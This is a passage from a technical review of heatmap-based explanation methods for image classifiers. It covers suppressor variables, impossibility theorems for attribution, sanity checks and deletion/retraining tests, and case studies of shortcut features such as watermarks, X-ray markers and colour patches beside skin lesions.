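| Bright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Someone who saw the map for the dim photograph would probably conclude that the model recognised the bird by its background.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general version, in which the disturbances in the two features are only partly correlated. If c is their correlation and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

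w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8 and a disturbance three times as strong in the first feature, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so keeping only the highest scores would not remove it. Wilming and colleagues showed that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and LRP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. A common check on heatmaps, which deletes highlighted features and looks for a drop in performance, also gives it a non-zero score. In the bird example, replacing the background with its average lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%, so a map that highlighted the background would pass this check.

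Suppressors can arise in images whenever neighbouring regions share a disturbance. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained classifiers to tell a T-shape from an L-shape on a noisy background. A linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy when the noise in each pixel was independent. With blurred noise, which gave nearby pixels similar values, accuracy rose to 100% even though the shapes were fainter. The classifier could presumably use the surrounding pixels to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. Across the benchmark, popular attribution methods often failed to pick out the shapes significantly better than random maps or edge detectors. However, the scoring counts any attribution outside the shapes as an error, even where the classifier uses those pixels.

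It is not clear how much suppressors distort heatmaps of ordinary photographs or scans. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) finds this distortion in simulations but notes that its size in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications.

### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that attributions should meet a minimum requirement, which they call the statistical association property:

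xⱼ receives significant non-zero importance ⇒ xⱼ is statistically associated with the label y

A method may give a score of zero to a feature that predicts the label, but it must not give a nonzero score to a feature that doesn't. Every method in the table breaks this rule in the bird example.

They justify the requirement by how people use attributions. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of tissue assumes it is related to cancer, and a scientist looking for unknown risk factors assumes the highlighted genes are related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. An attribution method would then highlight age, and a doctor could wrongly infer that older patients are more likely to have the disease.

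Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero, and they do so by using the training data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, takes the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the bird example, the output equals z and does not vary with the light, so the bird scores 1 and the background scores 0.

This solution can produce false alarms in a search for spurious features, which are by definition associated with the label in the training data. Suppose the bird photographs also have a watermark, x₃, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, but the model gives it a weight of zero. The watermark's covariance with the output is 0.8, so Pattern highlights it even though the model does not use it. The statistical association property permits this error.

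A related method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each feature's weight by its covariance. The bird scores 1 · 1 = 1, the background −1 · 0 = 0 and the watermark 0 · 0.8 = 0. For a linear model, this picks out the features that both predict the label and affect the output. Haufe and colleagues report that newer methods extend the idea to non-linear models and have the required property under stated conditions.

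### Describing the model or describing the data

Others think an attribution should describe what the model computes. The bird model subtracts the background, so on this view a map that left the background out would misrepresent the model.

Much of this debate has been about SHAP, which has to fill in the features it removes. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the remaining features, while the conditional version uses values that are plausible given those features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the interventional version gives credit only to features that the model uses.

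The conditional version can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a classifier uses only the bird, but every training image with a bird also has water, and the strengths of the two always match. When conditional SHAP hides the bird, it estimates the bird's strength from the water, so it divides the credit equally between them. It doesn't solve the suppressor problem either. For the pale bird in dim light, it gives half the score to the bird and half to the background.

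The 2020 paper compared the two versions on a model of loan defaults, testing how effectively applicants could change their predicted risk by moving a feature to its average. The interventional version was more useful. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) quotes the paper's conclusion that being true to the model is "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI", and objects that this separates the model from the people it affects. Haufe and colleagues object more specifically that a change can lower the predicted risk of default without lowering the real risk.

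The two sides are considering different changes. If someone edits the photograph to darken only the background by 2 units, the bird model's score rises by 2, so the background matters to the model. If the light in the scene had been dimmer by 2 units, both regions would have darkened and the score would have stayed the same. Haufe and colleagues make the same observation about an almost identical example, and write that such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

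Numerical measures differ in the same way. The bird model's accuracy is 100% at every level of light, but replacing the background with its average lowers its accuracy by 33 points. Pasting in a background from another photograph lowers accuracy to 67%, because the light on the bird and the background no longer matches. The drop is the same whether the new background comes from the same class or a random class, so the background gap is zero. A heatmap and a removal test can therefore both highlight a region that isn't a spurious feature. The model would make mistakes if a flash lit only the bird, but this weakness doesn't involve a correlation between background and label.

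Clark, Oliveira and colleagues point out in *Feature salience* (2026) that a watermark that is equally common in every class can be a suppressor if it overlaps the object, because a good model has to correct for it. In their experiment, heatmaps highlighted watermarks to a similar degree whether or not the watermarks predicted the class. Even if a highlighted watermark affects the output, the heatmap doesn't show whether the model follows it or corrects for it.

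Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex needs to know why, because the model may be using that input to remove the influence of sex from another one. Counting labelled images can show whether a suspected spurious feature is associated with the label. It is harder to determine whether the model relies on that feature, and a description of the model is more relevant to this than a description of the data.

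### Baselines, saturation and unfamiliar images

Even a heatmap that describes the model faithfully depends on the baseline, the input that the image is compared with. For a model that needs both bird and water, f = o · b, where o is the bird and b is the water, integrated gradients gives each region half of the score when the baseline contains neither. Sarpong and Commey instead use a baseline with only the first feature, here a bird without water, and the water then receives the entire score. The model and the image are the same, but the maps differ because the first divides up the change in score from an empty picture and the second the change from a bird on dry land.

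No baseline is neutral for photographs. Black pixels may be part of the picture, and the average ImageNet image is a uniform grey. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which maps with black and average baselines disagreed on the sign of most features. Another option is to average results over many baselines drawn from the training images. If half of those images contain the same watermark in the same place, and the watermark simply adds to the score, it receives only half the credit it would with a watermark-free baseline.

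Methods that use only the gradient at the image itself need no baseline, but they can miss a strong cue because of saturation. Sarpong and Commey use the function

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

Suppose a classifier's score rises from 0 to 0.993 as the strength x of a cue rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034, so a gradient map would make the cue look unimportant, although removing it would reduce the score to zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from 0 to 1 and recovers the 0.993. The small gradient does correctly indicate that weakening the cue slightly has little effect, since lowering x from 1 to 0.8 would reduce the score by only about 0.012.

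Many methods also evaluate the model on images unlike any in its training data. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP cover parts of the picture, and integrated gradients with a black baseline uses a series of darkened copies. If every training image of a waterbird contained water, the model was never trained on a waterbird against a blank background, and its response to one may be weak evidence of how it handles normal photographs. Filling the gaps with realistic content reduces this problem but requires a second model, which someone then has to validate. Sarpong and Commey also review evidence that a model can be altered to change its heatmaps without changing its predictions on ordinary data.

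### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP share two mathematical properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the image and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its heatmap is the sum of their heatmaps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any method with both properties can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the class of possible models is rich enough.

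The four simple models in the table show why. Each model's score depends only on the strength of a cue, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and changes linearly between the listed values. The user wants to know whether the score would change if the cue were 20% fainter.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Cue's attribution | Effect of fading the cue by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
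| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Score falls by 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Score falls by 2 |

The attribution equals the score at 1 minus the score at 0, so it is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D. Any rule for reading the heatmaps has to treat A and B alike. If it reports an effect with probability p when it sees an attribution of 2, it is right about B with probability p and wrong about A with the same probability. Its sensitivity (the chance of detecting a real effect) is p, and its specificity (the chance of correctly reporting no effect) is 1 − p. The theorem extends this result to models with many features. In the worst case,

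sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which someone could match by ignoring the heatmap and tossing a coin.

The requirement for a rich class of models means, roughly, that a model's behaviour near the image must not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere. For a linear model, an attribution can reveal exactly how the output will change.

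The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of integrated gradients, which is both complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once, which is not quite accurate. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Models B and D change abruptly near the image, but networks trained on real photographs may rarely do so. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but only experiments can show how often heatmaps mislead in practice. It doesn't cover raw gradients or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, but that doesn't make them reliable.

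*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about models whose features are strongly correlated, as a spurious feature and the object often are. Two equally accurate models may then differ in which feature they rely on more. Any ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the features as tied. This is a problem for a developer who inspects one network and assumes that a retrained copy will behave the same way, but less so for someone auditing a single finished network.

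### What the theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues say gradients can still answer questions about very small changes, since that is what a gradient measures. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. In the table, one evaluation at 0.8 distinguishes A from B and C from D. Measuring Δ, the drop in score when a cue is removed, is a direct test of the same kind.

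The theorem also doesn't rule out using heatmaps to find cues that nobody has suspected yet. Heatmaps used this way don't have to be reliable on every model, as long as they point to real cues often enough to be worth checking.

Completeness also allows one exact inference about a known cue. Suppose the baseline is the same image with only the cue removed. Every pixel outside the cue equals its baseline value, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero, and the scores inside the cue add up to

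f(x) − f(x without the cue) = Δ

The heatmap's total then matches the numerical measure by construction, so the match is not independent confirmation. The heatmap doesn't save any work either, because the user must first produce the image without the cue, and can then calculate Δ with two evaluations of the model.

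## General tests of whether a heatmap reflects the model

To check a heatmap against the measured effect of a cue, users need a copy of the image without the cue, which most don't have. Researchers have therefore developed tests that work on any classifier and any attribution method. The least demanding tests check only whether the heatmap changes when the model changes.

### Randomisation checks

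Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap reflects the model in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Neither the randomised network nor the one trained on shuffled labels has learned how images relate to their correct classes, so a method that produces nearly the same heatmap for them as for the properly trained network can't be explaining what that network learned.

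| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights plausible parts of the object |

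Gradient times input and integrated gradients give ambiguous results because both multiply gradients by pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels always score zero, so the digit's outline stays visible whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the products still looked like the images.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why some heatmaps resemble line drawings. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so its pixels all get the same value. The pattern changes at edges, which makes them stand out even if the filters are random. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

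If a method's heatmaps are the same for every network, they can't reveal whether a particular network has learned to use a hospital tag. The test for this problem compares heatmaps from a trained network with those from one that has learned nothing. Passing shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights in some way, and a method that converted the weights into random speckle would also pass. An auditor instead needs to distinguish two competent networks that differ in how much they rely on one cue.

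### Objections to the checks

Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on how researchers compare the maps. In a 2018 reply, Sundararajan and Taly showed that it passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

The choice of images also matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network's heatmap may therefore highlight the digit, as a trained network's should, so the two maps can match even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It therefore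 passed the check, as the plain gradient did, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly on the weight check but clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the class score. They give two reasons. The first is that noisy maps have an advantage. A common measure of the similarity of two maps A and B, SSIM, compares them patch by patch:

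SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance and the similarity are both about zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of gradients' success on the test may not come from sensitivity to the model.

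The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can use the grass, and a correct heatmap should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one region's activations are at least ten times as large as those of another region with the same number of units, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem the weaker region has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one to a positive input at the next unit. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip layers preserve even more. Randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should hardly have changed. Binder and colleagues accept the check as a yes-or-no test but not as a way of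 ranking methods.

Researchers still use the check in roughly that way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these shortcomings and runs it as a complementary diagnostic. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can look like edge drawings. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the areas highlighted before and after randomising all the weights shared only 4% of their combined area, so the maps were not simply edge drawings.

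### Deletion and insertion

A more demanding test examines whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and records the class score after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary of a deletion curve, the area over the perturbation curve:

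AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 1 to L, averaged over images

Here L is the number of steps and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps. If removing pixels in the heatmap's order lowers a class probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three steps, the AOPC is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.425. If removing them in random order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the AOPC is 0.175. The difference of 0.25 is the heatmap's advantage over chance.

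Deletion resembles the removal tests that measure reliance on a known cue, except that the heatmap determines which pixels are removed. If the first pixels removed form a watermark and the score collapses, the collapse is the evidence of reliance, and the heatmap only suggested where to look. The score also covers only one class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that most tests of this kind don't show whether a region favours the predicted class over a similar one, such as a husky over a shih-tzu.

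As with other edited images, the main difficulty is that pictures with pixels removed differ from those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them. Much of the original network's drop in accuracy must therefore have come from the difference between the altered pictures and its training pictures.

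The colour used to replace deleted pixels can also change which method ranks first. Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge filter on a network that classified small photographs. Gradient times input ranked first when they used the average colour, and SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should barely affect the output if the heatmap is good, the edge filter was among the best methods and gradient times input was last. An edge filter gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas loses little information. The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement, they never scored above 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present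 their results as a warning rather than a general estimate.

A map can do better than chance on a deletion test without depending on what the model learned. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps computed from a completely randomised ResNet-34 did slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the network's architecture alone favours certain parts of a picture.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch on the modified images, and measure how far accuracy falls. In an artificial problem with 16 features, only four of them informative, they ranked the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features had been removed.

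On three large image collections, deleting the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than deleting random pixels did. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better. One is a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other is VarGrad, which uses their variance.

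Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it means that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network. This is a serious problem when searching for spurious features. Suppose a network detects pneumonia purely from a hospital tag that is right 95% of the time, and the lungs would allow 97% accuracy. Without the tag, this network could only guess. A new network trained on scans without the tag would learn to use the lungs and reach 97%, while one trained on scans without the lungs would use the tag and reach 95%. ROAR would therefore score a heatmap that wrongly highlighted the lungs above one that correctly highlighted the tag. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is a different one and that accuracy may not fall while redundant features remain.

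Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR tests whether a method finds all the features relevant to the task, not whether it finds those that influenced the model. They also point out that a feature shared by two classes may count against the predicted class and get a strongly negative score. It then survives when the experimenter deletes the highest-scoring features first, and the new network can learn the class from it. In one test of integrated gradients, deleting the 90% of features with the largest absolute scores brought accuracy below the level for random deletion, as expected from a good heatmap.

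Their preferred alternative is to keep the highest-scoring features and retrain on those. In the X-ray example, this would still favour the wrong heatmap, since a network trained on the lungs alone reaches 97% and one trained on the tag alone reaches 95%. A version that needs less compute retrains only the final layer of the original network, which keeps the test closer to that network. However, retraining the final layer is a standard way to change which features a network relies on, so even this version may not measure the original network's reliance.

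*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is also persistently biased towards blurry maps. Grad-CAM's coarse maps might therefore score higher than sharper ones even if they were no more faithful.

### Scores for overlap with a region

Other tests compare the heatmap with an outlined region, usually the object. Three scores are common:

- **Pointing game:** the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region.
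- **Relevance mass accuracy:** the sum of positive scores inside the region divided by the sum of all positive scores. This is the attribution share with negative scores left out.
- **Intersection over union:** |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|, where H is the set of pixels that score above a chosen threshold and R is the region.

All three measure localisation. Suppose a picture has 100 equal squares, 20 showing a bird and 80 showing water. One classifier uses only the bird and another uses only the water. A bird-shaped heatmap highlights 24 squares, 18 of them on the bird, so its intersection over union with the bird is 18 / (24 + 20 − 18) = 0.69. A water-shaped heatmap also highlights 24 squares, but only 2 are on the bird, so its score is 2 / (24 + 20 − 2) = 0.05.

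| Classifier and heatmap (invented) | Fall in score without bird | Fall in score without water | Peak on bird | Relevance mass on bird | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bird, bird-shaped map | 5 | 0 | Yes | 80% | 0.69 |
| Uses water, bird-shaped map | 0 | 5 | Yes | 80% | 0.69 |
| Uses water, water-shaped map | 0 | 5 | No | 10% | 0.05 |

The bird-shaped map gets the same high scores whether or not the classifier relies on the bird, and the map that correctly shows the reliance on water gets the lowest scores. A high score on the object therefore establishes a heatmap's faithfulness only if other evidence, such as a removal test or an experiment with a planted cue, has already shown that the model uses the object.

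### Maps that never consult the model

Overlap scores also need a baseline, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the frame and objects tend to have sharp edges. A central blob or an edge filter can score well without using the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, included both of these baselines and a random map when they studied a network that detects AI-generated product photographs. They took 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region and compared each heatmap with the outline of that region. They also ran a deletion test, in which they blurred the highlighted areas and measured the fall in the detector's score. The table shows some of their results, with 95% intervals for the advantage over the random map in the deletion test.

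| Map | Pointing game | Relevance mass | Deletion advantage over random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.168 | – |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.216 | +0.037 (−0.055 to +0.098) |
| Edge filter | 0.650 | 0.252 | +0.015 (−0.009 to +0.040) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | +0.176 (+0.139 to +0.220) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.207 | +0.119 (+0.088 to +0.158) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.205 | 0.161 | −0.002 (−0.027 to +0.036) |

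The edge filter scored higher in the pointing game than every method that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs. Occlusion's score of 0.605 would have looked like strong evidence if it had been compared only with the random map. The peak of the integrated gradients map fell inside the edited region in only 17% of photographs, but blurring the areas the method highlighted affected the detector more than blurring random areas. This may be partly because editing tools sometimes leave traces outside the intended region.

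In the deletion test, 12 of the 15 attribution methods beat the random map, and the other three were all variants of Grad-CAM. These results depend on the detector. An earlier version labelled 96 out of 100 edited photographs as real, and no method beat the random map on it. With that version, the choice between replacing deleted areas with a blur or with the average colour also determined whether one family of methods had a measured advantage or disadvantage.

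The study also involved a real spurious feature, because the genuine photographs and the generated images had different file formats. The first detector separated them almost perfectly, scoring 0.9999 out of 1, but the score fell to 0.7254 when Kuturin and colleagues re-encoded the generated test images in the format of the genuine ones. They found the problem through this controlled change to the test set, not with a heatmap.

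Some measures give high ratings to maps that contain no information. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, examined Average Drop, which dims each pixel according to its heatmap score and measures how much confidence the model loses. A map that gives every pixel the maximum score leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect rating. They also tested ROAD, which fills deleted pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings and compares the effects of deleting the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring pixels. ROAD gave low ratings to all the uninformative maps they tried, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that it shares ROAR's bias towards blurry maps.

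### A benchmark with an uninformative background

To find out which scores identify good heatmaps, Domeniconi and colleagues needed pictures for which they knew what the network relied on. They pasted circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, giving six classes. Every class drew its backgrounds from the same distribution, so the background could not predict the label, and the test pictures used scenes absent from training. The networks still reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes, which justifies judging a heatmap against the shape's outline.

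Of the scores tested, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the similarity between heatmaps and outlines, and a combination of ROAD with two other measures had the strongest.

Domeniconi and colleagues count any importance a heatmap assigns to the background as an error, which is too strict. A network can tell an empty circle from a filled one only by using the pixels inside the ring, and in an empty circle those pixels show background. Suppressor variables raise the same problem. Their benchmark does rule out a spurious link between background and class, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs.

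### Cues that spread inside the network

Comparing a heatmap with a cue's outline also assumes that the cue's influence stays where the cue is. The activation swaps that Wang and Lu made between images and their cue-free copies show that this often stops being true in deeper layers. They computed two quantities at every layer:

locality = difference in activations at the cue's position / difference in activations at all positions

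withdrawability = (f(x) − f_swap) / (f(x) − f(x without the cue))

Here f_swap is the class score after the swap at the cue's position. Suppose the cue raises a score from 4 to 9. If a swap at an early layer lowers the score to 4.5, withdrawability is (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 4) = 0.9. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 8.5, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the cue's effect now reaches the output through other positions.

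Wang and Lu tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Locality fell before withdrawability in 80% to 89% of image pairs, depending on the dataset and network. In 86% to 93% of pairs, withdrawability eventually dropped and stayed low, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Editing the cue out of the image itself still removes its whole effect, so the finding doesn't undermine tests that remove the cue from the input.

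Grad-CAM might show a cue's influence in the wrong place because information about the cue can spread to other positions within the network, although Wang and Lu did not test any heatmaps. In Waterbirds images, the cue is the background, and the rest of the image is the bird. If information about the water has reached the bird's position by the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM could highlight the bird even though the network relies on the water. This inference could be wrong, because a difference in activations need not affect the class score, and Grad-CAM gives little weight to channels that don't affect it. A direct test would use the same pairs of images to compare the share of Grad-CAM's attribution that falls on the background with the drop in class score when the background changes.

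## Shortcuts found by inspecting heatmaps of real datasets

Researchers have used heatmaps to expose spurious features in real datasets, including datasets that had been in use for years. These cases are the main practical argument for heatmaps. In some of them, though, the heatmap contributed much less than in others, because researchers already knew about the cue or had another way to find it.

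### The watermark on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image as one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on horses, but the network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a line of text in a bottom corner. The text was a photo archive's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

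When Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap, especially since Clark and colleagues later re-examined the case and found that heatmaps can highlight a watermark whether or not it predicts the class. However, the edits are only examples, so they don't show how often the tag changes the prediction across the test set.

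In this case, the heatmap can reasonably be credited with revealing the cue. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so relying on the tags did not lower the classifier's test accuracy. Anyone scrolling through the horse pictures could have seen the tags, but would have had little reason to think that a classifier used them.

### COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

In 2020 many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital.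 It did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, even though its positive and negative training images came from the same region.

The measured drop was therefore the first evidence of a problem. DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for it. The drop persisted with simpler models, with a simpler set of labels, and when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

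They then used heatmaps to look for the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the laterality markers that show which side of the patient is which. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, noted that the maps sometimes highlighted such features instead of the lungs.

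To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the detector used the patient's position. These edits support two of the suspicions raised by the maps but don't test whether the detector relied on the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

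The heatmaps helped narrow the search for the markers but weren't the only way to find them. The 2018 pneumonia study had already found a network that used a similar marker. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and these networks often added or removed markers. The generated images show differences between the datasets without the need for an attribution method.

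An external test can also miss cues present at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector could use it and still do well on the external test. They conclude that external testing alone is not enough and recommend using explanation methods as well.

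Heatmaps are much less useful when the cue covers the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect one difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could distinguish positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This shows that the cues exist in COVIDx, but not how much any COVID detector relies on them.

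### When the follow-up test is weak

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published detectors on 20,515 X-rays from UK hospitals. The best detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, was 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds and 0.71 in Spain. The detector's Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but finer, gradient-based maps also highlighted tubes, heart-monitor wires and written annotations.

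Harkness and colleagues list guided backpropagation among their methods, but its maps barely changed in the randomisation checks. Wires and letters have sharp edges, so they might stand out in a guided backpropagation map even if the detector did not rely on them.

In a follow-up experiment, Harkness and colleagues trained the three best detectors again on X-rays cropped to the lungs, which removed many of the annotations. The best detector's AUROC in Leeds fell from 0.78 to 0.77. They suggest that the cropped-out annotations had been helping the detector, but a difference of 0.01 between two separately trained networks could have other causes. Many of the wires and tubes also remained visible after cropping. Erasing or swapping the annotations while keeping the detector fixed would have been a more direct test.

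A classifier can also rely on a spurious feature even when its heatmap highlights the right region. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux in which LRP maps highlighted the same parts of the lungs that radiologists considered important, but their tests still showed signs of dataset bias. A cue inside the lungs, such as a difference in contrast, could produce this result.

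### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Some skin-lesion photographs in the ISIC collection contain coloured patches, which are colour charts placed on the skin next to the lesion. These patches are a well-known spurious feature that researchers can measure without a heatmap. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

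They trained a classifier on these images, then edited the test images by replacing the patches on benign images with artificial skin and pasting patches onto malignant images. They left out malignant images in which the pasted patch covered the lesion. They also trained a second classifier after removing the patches from the training images.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained without patches |
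|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% correct | 99.9% correct |
| The same images, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

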